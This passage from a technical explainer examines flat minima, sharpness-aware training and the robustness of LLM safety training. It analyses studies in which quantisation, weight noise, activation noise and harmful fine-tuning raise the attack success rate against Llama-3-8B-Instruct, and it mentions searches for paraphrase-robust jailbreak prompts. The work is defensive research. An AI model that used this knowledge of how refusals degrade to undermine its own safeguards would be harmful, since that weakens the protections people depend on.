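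Qwen2.5-7B also had a basin for safety in the direction of its developer's further fine-tuning, but not every direction has one. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, all four scores were at their worst from the smallest plotted step onward. This is the pattern of the trough, with a few very steep directions among billions of harmless ones. A wide basin is therefore evidence of robustness to random noise of a stated size, but not to the worst-case perturbation.

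### Why flat minima might generalise

Researchers first became interested in flat minima because of generalisation, which is how well a model does on new data from the same source as its training data. The intuition is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, which can raise the loss a lot at a sharp minimum but hardly changes it at a flat one.

PAC-Bayes theory gives a more precise argument. It concerns a random choice of weights rather than a single trained model. Let P be a probability distribution over weights that someone fixes before seeing the m training examples, and Q one that may depend on them. In the version that Zhuang and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − a,

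average loss on new data ≤ average training loss + 4√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/a)) / m),

where both averages are over weights drawn from Q. The standard theorem assumes a bounded loss, such as an error rate between 0 and 1.

Let Q be the trained weights θ plus Gaussian noise of scale ρ. The average training loss under Q is the clean training loss plus Rob_ρ(θ), so the average gap appears directly in the bound, where it is often called expected sharpness. If P is the same noise around the starting weights θ₀, the KL term is ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2ρ²). More noise shrinks this term but increases the gap. At a flat minimum the gap grows slowly with ρ, so ρ can be larger and the bound tighter.

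This form of the bound gives no useful numerical guarantee for large models. Chen and colleagues put the distance between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B at about 26. With ρ = 0.003, the KL term is about 37 million, so it would take some 600 million training examples to bring the last term of the bound below 1. A bound above 1 guarantees nothing, because an error rate can never exceed 1. The theory gives a reason to try flat minima, but experiments have to show whether they help.

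Even a tight bound would promise little about safety, for three reasons:

- It covers new examples from the same source as the training data, and attackers write prompts precisely to differ from those.
- It limits an average, which can be low while a few kinds of request still get harmful answers.
- It applies to whatever loss the developer chose. A model that complies with every request could sit at a perfectly flat minimum of a loss that rewards compliance.

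Flatness at the end of safety training may also not last. Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. But fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of safety-trained models from near zero to as much as 85.7%.

### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used rescaling to challenge the whole argument for flat minima. They argued that if rescaling changes the sharpness but not the outputs, sharpness alone cannot explain generalisation. They used rectifier networks, whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the input of such a unit by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the next layer can undo the change.

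The smallest example has one weight in each of two layers. For an input x the output is a · max(0, wx). The only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is ½(aw − 1)² for positive w. The weights w = 1, a = 1 give zero loss, and so do w = 10, a = 0.1. The two networks give the same output for every input. At these minima the second derivatives are a² along w and w² along a, so the trace of the Hessian is a² + w².

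| | w = 1, a = 1 | w = 10, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Average gap at ρ = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Average gap with noise of 1% of each weight | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The same absolute noise produces a gap 50 times larger in the second network. Increasing w further can make this ratio arbitrarily large, because the trace grows without limit.

Dinh and colleagues prove that the same is true of the largest eigenvalue. For the worst-case gap at a fixed radius, they shrink the first layer until the norm of its weights equals the radius, and enlarge the second layer to compensate. A permitted perturbation can then set the whole first layer to zero, which makes the network give the same output for every input. The worst-case loss is therefore at least that of the best constant answer, however well the original network generalises.

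The usual reply is adaptive sharpness, which scales the perturbation to the weights, as in the last row of the table. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, divide each weight's perturbation by the size of that weight before measuring the length of the whole perturbation. The permitted region is then an ellipsoid, longer in the directions of large weights, instead of a sphere. They prove that this measure stays the same under any rescaling of this kind that leaves the loss unchanged. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) similarly multiplies a curvature measure by the squared length of the weights. In the example, the curvature along w is a², and multiplying it by w² gives a²w², which is 1 for both networks.

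Adaptive sharpness, which removes the dependence on scale, also predicted generalisation better than ordinary sharpness in experiments by Kwon and colleagues. They trained networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout, and ranked them by sharpness and by the difference between test and training loss. The rank correlation was 0.17 for ordinary sharpness and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness. The later and broader study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which concentrated on transformers (the type of network behind current language models), found that even adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation.

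### Comparing two models at the same noise

The objection matters for language models because they can be rescaled in the same way. In Llama-3 and Qwen2, for example, each feed-forward block contains a pair of weight matrices where one can be multiplied by 10 and the other divided by 10 without changing the output. Liu and colleagues add noise of the same absolute size to both models. The model with the larger gap may have more fragile safety training, or some of its weights may just be smaller, so the same noise changes them by a larger percentage.

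The comparison is still valid, but only for showing which of these two sets of stored weights degrades more under noise of this absolute size. To show which developer's training method found the flatter solution, the noise should be proportional to the weights.

The problem affects the other perturbations used by Liu and colleagues less. They scale activation noise to the activations. Quantisation methods usually set the rounding step from the range of the weights in each group, so multiplying all of a layer's weights by 10 also multiplies the rounding errors by 10 and leaves the relative error unchanged.

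Another option is to match perturbations by the damage they do to ordinary text prediction. For two models, that would mean raising the noise in each until its average loss on the same text has risen by the same amount, and then comparing the rise in ASR. The same method can compare two perturbations of one model. W4A4 quantisation and weight noise at σ = 1.5 raise the perplexity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost equally, to 13.86 and 13.89, but their effects on safety differ:

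| Grader | Clean ASR | ASR under W4A4 | ASR under weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 10.7% | 25.7% | 15.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.3% | 37.0% | 15.3% |
| Refusal phrases | 13.3% | 41.3% | 21.7% |

According to all three graders, quantisation raised the attack success rate (ASR) by at least twice as many percentage points as random noise that worsened text prediction by the same amount.

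## Minimising the gap, the perturbed loss or both

A developer who wants a model to withstand perturbations can train it to minimise the perturbed loss, the gap between the perturbed and clean losses, or a mixture of the two. The choice matters because the gap can shrink when the perturbed loss falls or when the clean loss rises. If only the clean loss rises, the model gets worse on clean inputs and no better on perturbed ones.

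### Why the gap looks like a good target

The gap is the perturbed loss minus the clean loss, so it measures a model's sensitivity to perturbation separately from its skill on the unperturbed task. If a model's loss on a difficult text is 2.0 and weight noise raises it to 2.1, nearly all of the perturbed loss comes from the difficulty of the text. The gap includes only the 0.1 that the noise added.

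A program can also compute the gap during training. For the worst-case gap, it uses the gradient at the current weights to find the direction in which the loss rises fastest, then moves the weights a short distance that way and evaluates the model to get an approximate perturbed loss. Zhuang and colleagues describe the gap as easy to compute and feasible to minimise directly. This requires a second gradient computation at each step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

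When the perturbation changes the input, training can minimise one version of the gap by penalising any difference between the model's output on the altered input and its output on the clean one. This needs no labels, so developers can use prompts for which nobody has written a correct reply.

The gap alone is a poor training target, because a model that gives the same reply to every prompt has a gap of zero under any rewording. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Revisited*, Yue, Jiang and colleagues (2023) make the same objection for weight perturbations. They argue that minimising sharpness alone finds flat areas rather than minima, so training may settle where the loss is still large. Practical methods therefore combine the gap with either the unperturbed or the perturbed loss.

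### What a weighted sum rewards

Let f be the clean loss, f_p the perturbed loss and h = f_p − f the gap. One obvious combination is the clean loss plus λ times the gap, where the developer chooses the weight λ:

f + λh = (1 − λ)f + λf_p.

For λ between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the two losses, so a solution that is worse on both never scores better. At λ = 1, only the perturbed loss remains. Above 1, the clean loss has a negative weight, so raising it improves the score if the perturbed loss stays the same.

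Another combination starts from the perturbed loss:

f_p + λh = (1 + λ)f_p − λf.

Here the clean loss has a negative weight for every positive λ, so even a λ of 0.1 rewards a higher clean loss. The formula is the previous one with λ increased by one.

The effect is easy to see with two hypothetical solutions:

| | Clean loss f | Perturbed loss f_p | Gap h | f_p + h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
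| Solution B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

B is worse than A both with and without the perturbation. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of refusing a harmful request, A refuses 82% of the time without the perturbation and 61% with it, while B refuses 55% and 52% of the time. Yet B has the lower score in the last column. With f_p + λh, A scores 0.50 + 0.30λ and B scores 0.65 + 0.05λ, so B scores lower once λ exceeds 0.6. With f + λh, B scores lower once λ exceeds 1.6.

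The one good reason to choose B is that the model may later meet larger perturbations than those used in training. Small gaps near a minimum grow roughly with the square of the perturbation's size, so perturbations 1.41 times larger would double both gaps, giving a perturbed loss of 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B. f + λh can therefore serve as an estimate of the perturbed loss at √λ times the training size, and choosing a weight above 1 assumes that the model will meet larger perturbations. But the quadratic rule fails for large perturbations, and a developer who expects them can train with them instead. For prompts, the estimate has no clear meaning, because there is no standard measure of how much a request has been reworded.

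Large values of λ have worked, at least for image classifiers. Yue and colleagues used f + λh with a range of weights to train networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. The best values of λ were between about 4.6 and 15.7, so the weight on the clean loss was as low as −14.7. These values gave slightly lower average test error than λ = 1 in all four combinations of network and dataset. For the larger network on CIFAR-10, the error was 2.74%, compared with 2.94% for λ = 1.

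For the smaller network on CIFAR-10, the clean loss was lower with the larger weight (0.0089) than with λ = 1 (0.0339), contrary to what the formula might suggest. Ordinary training gave 0.0026. The two sharpness-aware solutions were about equally flat. Yue and colleagues call this surprising and leave the explanation open. One possible explanation is that the gap mainly reflects the steepness of the loss surface for most of training. The slope is zero at every minimum, including the lowest, so penalising it need not drive training away from good solutions.

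The trade in the A and B example can still happen. Yue and colleagues also built a two-dimensional surface with a sharp minimum at a loss of 0.28 and a flat one at 0.36. From the same starting point, training reached the sharp minimum with λ = 1 and λ = 1.5, but the flat one with λ = 19. A developer can use the algebra to work out which of two solutions scores better, but whether the optimiser reaches that solution depends on the path training takes.

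### TRADES and the constant classifier

The same subtraction appeared in work on image classifiers before anyone applied it to safety training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, consider an attacker who can change each input by at most a distance ε. They split the resulting error rate into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

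The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of clean inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so a small change can flip the answer. The boundary error is therefore the worst-case gap, measured in errors instead of loss.

Their toy example shows how a useless classifier can have a gap of zero. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes.

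| | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that follows the stripes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier that always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The first classifier is perfect on clean inputs, but every input is close enough to a neighbouring stripe for the attacker to change the answer. The second ignores its input, so the attacker cannot change its answer.

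In this example, minimising the perturbed error instead of the gap would not help, since the constant classifier does better on that measure too. The problem is the choice of perturbation. Moving an input into the next stripe changes its correct label, so a classifier should change its answer. The equivalent mistake with a language model would be to treat a harmful request and a harmless one as versions of the same prompt.

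TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues derive from this split, replaces the error rates with losses that gradients can reduce. For a classifier F, an input x with label y, and an altered input x′, it minimises the average of

L(F(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(F(x), F(x′)),

where the maximum is over all x′ within ε of x. The first term compares the clean output with the correct label, and the second compares the clean and perturbed outputs with each other. The second term is not exactly f_p − f, because it also penalises changes for the better. It is the label-free form, so unlabelled images can help to train it. To find x′, the program takes a series of steps that increase the difference between the outputs. It starts from a slightly randomised copy of x, because at x itself the difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

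In this formula λ divides the robustness term, so it has the opposite effect to the λ in the weighted sums above. In the toy example, a very large λ leads to the classifier that follows the stripes, and a λ close to zero leads to the constant classifier.

Zhang and colleagues measured the intermediate cases on CIFAR-10:

| Weight on the robustness term (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap (points) |
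|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 34.1 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1 |

The gap shrinks with each row of the table, but the main reason changes. Between weights of 0.1 and 1, about four fifths of the reduction comes from better accuracy under attack, whereas between 3 and 5, about two thirds comes from worse accuracy on clean images. A reader who looked only at the gap, in the last column, would miss this change.

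The extra term still helped at a moderate weight. In a separate comparison with a larger network, an earlier method by Madry and colleagues, which minimises the perturbed loss alone, reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 47.0% under attack. TRADES with a weight of 1 did better on both, with 88.6% and 49.1%. Raising the weight to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 84.9% but increased accuracy under attack to 56.6%.

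### SAM and GSAM

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies the worst-case idea to weights. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move a distance ρ in that direction, to a point where the loss is higher, and compute the gradient there.
3. Return to the original weights and update them using the second gradient.

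SAM thus minimises an approximation of the perturbed loss, f_p. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) writes the objective as the clean loss f plus the gap h between perturbed and clean loss, which is f + λh with λ = 1. The gap is part of the objective, but training does not minimise it separately.

The perturbed loss can fall while the gap grows. If the unperturbed loss f falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and the perturbed loss f_p falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.35. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, search for prompts that still work when paraphrased. They generate paraphrases of each candidate prompt and pick the candidate whose worst paraphrase has the lowest loss. This minimises the perturbed loss, although they describe it as equivalent to shrinking the sharpness gap.

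Zhuang and colleagues objected that SAM doesn't always favour flat minima. A sharp minimum, such as Solution A, can have a lower perturbed loss than a flatter one if its clean loss is low enough. They wanted training to reduce both the perturbed loss f_p, to keep the loss low throughout the neighbourhood, and the gap h, because they expected a flatter minimum to do better on new data.

They also objected to adding λh to f_p, because the gradients of the two terms can conflict. A step that shrinks the gap may raise the perturbed loss or slow its fall. Their method, GSAM, splits the gradient of the clean loss f into parts parallel and perpendicular to the gradient of f_p. It then takes SAM's step and adds a small step uphill along the perpendicular part. Because this added step is small and perpendicular to the gradient of f_p, it raises f but leaves f_p almost unchanged, so the gap shrinks.

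A two-dimensional example makes the difference concrete. Let the gradient of f_p be (1, 0) and that of f be (1.2, 0.5), and take a step of size 0.1 with a weight of 0.4 on the extra term. To first order, the changes are:

| | Perturbed loss | Clean loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | −0.100 | −0.120 | +0.020 |
| Weighted sum, f_p + 0.4h | −0.092 | −0.100 | +0.008 |
| GSAM | −0.100 | −0.110 | +0.010 |

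Under SAM, the clean loss falls faster than the perturbed loss, so the gap widens. The weighted sum limits this widening but reduces the perturbed loss less than SAM does. GSAM limits it almost as well and reduces the perturbed loss as much as SAM does. The clean loss still falls overall, but more slowly than under SAM.

GSAM is therefore safer than the weighted sum in the A and B example, because small GSAM steps avoid the move from A to B, which would raise the perturbed loss from 0.50 to 0.65. But GSAM can still raise the clean loss when the perturbed loss stays the same, since this narrows the gap. From A, it could in principle drift to a solution with a clean loss of 0.45 and a perturbed loss of 0.50. *Domain-Generalization to Improve Learning in Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2025) criticises GSAM for sacrificing a lower minimum for a flatter one in this way.

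Zhuang and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a transformer called ViT-B/32:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AdamW (ordinary training) | 71.4% |
| SAM | 73.6% |
| Weighted sum, f_p + λh | 75.4% |
| GSAM | 76.8% |

The weighted sum came second, beating SAM by 1.8 points even though every positive λ gives the clean loss a negative weight. But Zhuang and colleagues tried only values of λ up to 0.5, so the comparison provides little evidence about large weights. They also tested a reversed version of GSAM, which follows the gradient of f and adds a perpendicular step that lowers f_p without changing f. It performed about as well as GSAM, which suggests that raising the clean loss was not essential to the improvement.

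These figures are accuracies on new photographs, so they measure generalisation, not resistance to weight noise. The advantage over SAM has also been hard to repeat. When Yue and colleagues trained an existing ImageNet model for three more epochs, SAM, GSAM and their own weighted method all reached 18.01% error, against 18.17% for ordinary training. *Do Sharpness-based Optimizers Improve Generalization in Medical Image Analysis?* (Hassan, Vakanski and Xian, 2024) tested five sharpness-based methods on breast ultrasound images, and only plain SAM improved all four networks tested.

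### Sharpness as a separate penalty in later work

In language modelling, even SAM can do more harm than good. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, pretrained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters on web text. SAM usually gave a slightly higher loss on unseen text than AdamW, the standard optimiser, despite using about twice the computation per step. The results for a model with 23.9 million parameters show that a failure to reduce sharpness was not the cause:

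| Training method | Loss on unseen text | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

Training with SAM cut the largest curvature of the loss by about three quarters, but the model still predicted text worse. Singh and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in which the model lowers the curvature by becoming more confident. The curvature depends partly on how the model's outputs respond to its weights, and partly on how the loss responds to those outputs. Greater confidence alone can shrink the second part. With two possible tokens, this part is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. The product p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, whether or not the favoured token is correct.

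In their measurements, this shortcut dominated SAM's effect on sharpness in language models, while in image models the two parts were of similar size. Their alternative, Functional-SAM, perturbs the weights only when calculating how the outputs change with the weights. The version in the table also scales the perturbation to match the optimiser. It improved on AdamW at every model size, including the largest, where its loss was 2.61 compared with AdamW's 2.63. The differences are small, but Singh and colleagues report that repeated runs vary only in about the fourth decimal place.

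Minimising the perturbed loss does not always make a model overconfident. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, SAM has the same effect as rewarding less confident predictions. Whether training raises or lowers confidence probably depends on the task and the model, so a developer who penalises sharpness should check the model's confidence as well as its loss.

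A different problem is that the penalty often reflects the slope of the loss more than its curvature. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, argue that this is true of SAM's gap for most of training. They fix the slope's contribution in advance and divide it by the gradient's length to get the radius, so anything beyond that fixed amount comes from curvature. They report better results than SAM and its variants on a range of benchmarks. But because the radius changes at every step, the gap this method reduces no longer describes a perturbation of a stated size.

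SAM's estimate of the worst case may also be poor. It takes one or a few steps along the gradient, and Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that this direction often lines up badly with the direction of greatest curvature. They periodically estimate the direction of greatest curvature and add its component perpendicular to the gradient. Without a correction like this, the gap measured during training can be small because the perturbation missed the worst direction.

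Even an accurate flatness measure would not guarantee good results on new data. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs a problem in which SAM moves towards a solution that fits the training data but generalises badly. The construction relies on SAM always moving the full distance ρ, however small the gradient, so a tiny misleading slope can move it significantly in the wrong direction. This is a worst case designed for a proof, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

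### Term, constraint or diagnostic

For a perturbation of known size, the perturbed loss is usually the right thing to minimise. It reflects both the model's skill and its sensitivity, and it measures how the model performs once the perturbation occurs. If the model will often run undisturbed, the clean loss deserves a positive weight as well. Minimising f + λh with λ between 0 and 1 covers both cases, and a solution like B can never beat one like A under this objective.

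A separate gap term makes most sense when there are no labels for the altered inputs, as long as another term ties the clean output to the right answer. A weight above 1 on f_p − f needs justification, such as evidence that it improves results on held-out data or under larger perturbations. A developer who uses such a weight has to track both the clean and the perturbed loss during training, because the gap can shrink while the model gets worse.

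Constraining the clean loss is safer than putting a large weight on the gap. Requiring a clean loss of at most 0.25 rules out B, and training can then reduce the perturbed loss as far as possible. A limit on the gap has the same weakness as a heavy penalty on it, because requiring a gap of at most 0.10 rules out A and leaves B.

*Antibody* (2026), a defence against harmful fine-tuning, applies a constraint to each training step. It starts from the gradient g of the safety-training loss and the gradient s of a sharpness loss, and looks for the update direction closest to g whose product with s is at least a chosen number a. The solution is g + μs, where

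μ = max(0, (a − s·g) / ‖s‖²).

If the ordinary safety step already reduces sharpness enough, μ is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise, the method adds just enough of s to meet the requirement. When a = 0, it removes only the part of the safety step that would increase sharpness, so a small step cannot raise the safety loss. When a is larger, even a small step can raise the safety loss if the two gradients conflict strongly enough.

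Training can also reach a low loss first and then look for flatter solutions. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin, 2026) does this with a rule for choosing the size of each gradient step. Once the loss is small, the steps bounce back and forth across the set of minimisers while drifting along it towards flatter points. The theory covers a class of locally quadratic losses, but the rule also reduced sharpness when used to fine-tune pretrained language models. Among solutions that all reach the minimum loss, choosing the flattest does not reduce clean performance.

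The gap is least risky as a diagnostic. Liu and colleagues use it to score each layer's sensitivity and decide which layers to train further. That training minimises the average perturbed loss, not the gap. Every layer's score subtracts the same clean loss, so ranking them by perturbed loss would give the same order. The weights also stay fixed during the measurement, so the model cannot get a better score by becoming worse at its task. This safeguard is lost if a developer saves several versions of a model during training and keeps the one with the smallest gap, because this would select B over A.

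## Safety training against weight and activation noise

Liu and colleagues start with a model that already refuses most harmful requests. They train it to refuse more, then adjust it slightly so that changes to its weights weaken its refusals less. Most of their results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### How easily the original model lost its refusals

Every perturbation raised the attack success rate (ASR) of the original Llama model, according to all three graders. W4A4 quantisation roughly tripled it, as measured by the refusal-phrase check. The milder W4A16 quantisation lowered task accuracy by only 2.5 points but about doubled the ASR measured by the HarmBench classifier, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

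Activation noise at α = 0.10 raised the ASR to 25.7% by the HarmBench classifier and 37.3% by Llama Guard 3, almost exactly the same as under W4A4. At the strongest activation noise, Llama Guard 3 classed 62.7% of replies as unsafe, but the HarmBench figure fell to 23.3%. Perplexity rose from 8.3 to 22.3 at that noise level, so many replies probably touched on harmful subjects without giving usable help.

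### Three stages of training

The first stage is ordinary safety training, which Liu and colleagues call first-order (FO) because it uses gradients from backpropagation. It takes 100 steps on 800 examples from an existing dataset, CB-Safety.

The second stage picks the layers to train further. For each layer ℓ, a program computes

S(ℓ) = S_noise(ℓ) + λ · S_quant(ℓ).

S_noise and S_quant are the layer's robustness gaps under random noise and quantisation, and λ sets the balance between them. Of Llama's 32 layers, numbered from 0, layers 24, 12, 31 and 29 scored highest.

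For small random noise, the gaps from perturbing each layer separately add up to the gap from perturbing all the layers together, because each layer's gap reflects its share of the Hessian's trace. Quantisation gaps may not add up, because rounding errors are fixed and those in two layers can reinforce or cancel each other.

The third stage takes ten zeroth-order (ZO) steps on the chosen layers. A ZO step estimates the gradient from loss values alone, without backpropagation, so the program does not have to keep every layer's activations in memory. The ZO stage needed about a third as much memory as the FO stage and took 152 seconds rather than 1,147.

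### Estimating a gradient from two losses

A ZO step draws a random Gaussian direction v, evaluates the loss a little way along it on both sides, and computes

ĝ = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v,

where β is the scale of the training noise. Suppose β is 0.001 and the two losses are 0.412 and 0.408. The loss rises by 0.004 between points 0.002 apart, measured in multiples of v, so the slope along v is 2. The estimate is 2v, and training moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues average eight such estimates per step.

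The estimate, averaged over all directions v, equals the gradient of the perturbed loss at noise scale β, so the training minimises the perturbed loss rather than the gap.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, explain why this can still flatten the loss surface. For small β, the perturbed loss is the clean loss plus (β²/2) · tr(H), so the average step follows the gradients of both terms. The clean loss usually dominates far from a minimum, but where its gradient is close to zero, the step mainly follows the trace term and moves the weights towards flatter points.

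Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small problem with many equally good solutions, some flatter than others. Ordinary gradient descent and ZO steps with β close to zero left the trace almost unchanged, while ZO steps with β = 0.1 reduced it. Larger values of β flattened the solution more but left a larger error in the loss. Zhang and colleagues also prove that ZO training approaches the flattest minimum of a convex loss, but their bound on the number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of weights, so it gives no guarantee for ten steps on a language model.

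Ten steps are few for ZO training because each gradient estimate is so noisy. With eight random directions among 8 billion weights, the typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.00003, so each update is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. ZO training can still make progress when the loss is sensitive to only a few directions, since movement along the others does little harm, but it usually needs many steps.

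Adding noise to the weights and then computing the gradient by backpropagation estimates the same average gradient far more precisely than ZO steps do. It needs more memory, which is the main practical reason to prefer ZO steps. Liu and colleagues compare ZO steps with ordinary training but not with this method, so their experiments cannot separate the benefit of ZO estimation from the benefit of training on noisy weights.

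### Why one step should shrink the gap

Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a single ZO step reduces the expected gap. The proof compares how fast the two losses change. Let η be the step size, G the length of the perturbed loss's gradient where FO training stopped, V the average squared length of the ZO estimate, and h a limit on the curvature of the loss in any direction. On average over the random directions:

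- the perturbed loss falls by at least ηG² − ½hη²V;
- the clean loss changes by at most ½hη²V, up or down;
- the gap therefore falls by at least ηG² − hη²V.

The theorem assumes that the gradient of the clean loss is zero, so a step of size η changes the clean loss by at most an amount proportional to η², while the perturbed loss falls in proportion to η. For small enough steps, the gap therefore shrinks because the perturbed loss falls, not because the clean loss rises.

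For example, with G = 1, h = 10 and V = 100, the expected gap is guaranteed to shrink for any step size η below G²/(hV) = 0.001. At η = 0.0005, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is 0.00025, so the expected gap falls by at least 0.00025. At η = 0.002, the terms are 0.002 and 0.004, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

The gradient may still be nonzero after a hundred training steps. If each step used eight examples, training went through the 800 examples only once. With a nonzero clean gradient g and a perturbed gradient g_ρ, a step changes the gap by about −η g_ρ·(g_ρ − g). The gap therefore widens if the step lowers the clean loss faster than the perturbed loss, as happens under SAM in the two-dimensional example above. Such a step is still useful because the perturbed loss falls, but the theorem's conclusion about the gap may not hold.

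The theorem also requires G to be above zero, because a ZO step cannot improve the perturbed loss if it is already at a minimum.

The explicit limit on the step size is unreliable because it relies on a bound for the estimate's variance that does not hold in general. The bound is 64dβ²L⁴, where d is the number of weights and L is the steepest slope the loss can have, so it shrinks to zero with β. But if the loss rises linearly along one weight with slope 1, the variance is d + 1 for every β, while the bound at β = 0.001 is only 0.000064d. The main argument still holds, since it needs only a finite V, but a developer cannot use it to determine which step sizes are safe.

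### What happened to the gaps

The table shows ASRs by the HarmBench classifier, with the gap in brackets.

| Perturbation | Original | After FO | After FO and ZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| W4A16 | 21.0% (10.3) | 9.0% (2.3) | 9.0% (2.0) |
| W4A4 | 25.7% (15.0) | 14.7% (8.0) | 12.3% (5.3) |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 16.7% (6.0) | 12.0% (5.3) | 10.7% (3.7) |
| Activation noise, α = 0.08 | 20.3% (9.7) | 15.3% (8.7) | 13.7% (6.7) |
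| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 25.7% (15.0) | 21.1% (14.4) | 19.9% (12.9) |

Ordinary safety training accounts for most of the improvement under quantisation. Under W4A4, it cut the gap by 7.0 points, and the ZO steps cut another 2.7. Under noise, ordinary safety training lowered the perturbed ASR mainly by lowering the clean ASR, so the gaps shrank much less.

In the W4A16 row, the gap fell from 2.33 to 2.00 points after the ZO steps, but this was not a safety gain, because the perturbed ASR stayed at 9.00% while the clean ASR rose from 6.67% to 7.00%. By the refusal-phrase check, the gap shrank from 6.3 to 2.3 points, mostly because the perturbed ASR fell from 13.67% to 10.00%. The clean ASR also rose slightly by that check.

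The clean rates all move in steps of 0.33 points, which suggests a test of 300 prompts. If so, the rise in clean ASR from 6.67% to 7.00% comes from a single reply. Under W4A4, the ZO steps reduced successful attacks by 7 according to the HarmBench classifier, 13 according to the refusal-phrase check and 22 according to Llama Guard 3. This is the best evidence for the method because all three graders found a reduction.

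### A missing control

Liu and colleagues also applied ten ZO steps to all the layers, and to layers chosen by SNIP and WANDA, two existing scores for deciding which weights a network can do without. The HarmBench results put the benefit in doubt:

| Llama model | Clean | W4A16 | W4A4 | Weight noise, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FO only | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% | 12.0% |
| ZO on all layers | 6.7% | 6.7% | 14.0% | 12.0% |
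| ZO on the proposed layers | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% | 10.7% |
| ZO on SNIP's layers | 7.0% | 11.3% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| ZO on WANDA's layers | 7.0% | 13.7% | 19.3% | 10.7% |

The theorem concerns Gaussian weight noise, but zeroth-order (ZO) steps on all layers did not improve robustness to it. At σ = 2, the attack success rate (ASR) was the same before and after the steps according to all three graders, and perplexity went from 21.7101 to 21.7099, so the steps had apparently hardly changed the model.

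ZO lowered the HarmBench figure at σ = 2 by exactly the same amount whether it was applied to the proposed layers, SNIP's layers or WANDA's. All three models also have a clean perplexity of 9.42, slightly above the FO model's 9.41. Updates to different layers are unlikely to have such similar effects, so something else probably changed in all three runs. It may be the file format, because Liu and colleagues list bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, as the checkpoint format for layer-specific training but not for the other stages. Saving the FO model in bfloat16, without any ZO steps, would show how much of the improvement comes from rounding alone.

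The refusal-phrase check shows no improvement at σ = 2. Liu and colleagues give two figures for the model with the proposed layers, 15.56% in their main results and 17.33% in the comparison of layer choices, and both are higher than the FO model's 14.67%. The first is a multiple of 1/900 but not of 1/300, so it may be an average over three draws of noise, and the second may come from a single draw. If so, the difference between draws is larger than the 1.3-point improvement that the HarmBench classifier found.

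Under quantisation, the choice of layers seems to matter a lot. Applying ZO to the proposed layers worked better than applying it to those chosen by SNIP or WANDA, as expected from a score that includes sensitivity to rounding. Applying ZO to all layers worked better still under W4A16, according to all three graders, but worse under W4A4. Applying ZO to WANDA's layers left the quantised model less safe than taking no ZO steps, even though WANDA's choice shares layers 29 and 31 with the proposed one.

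Liu and colleagues also compared ten ZO steps with ten more FO steps, and report a lower average ASR with the ZO steps under every perturbation. This does not show that the ZO steps improved the model, because the extra FO steps may have made it worse. That would have to explain any such difference at σ = 2, where ZO on all layers left the ASR unchanged.

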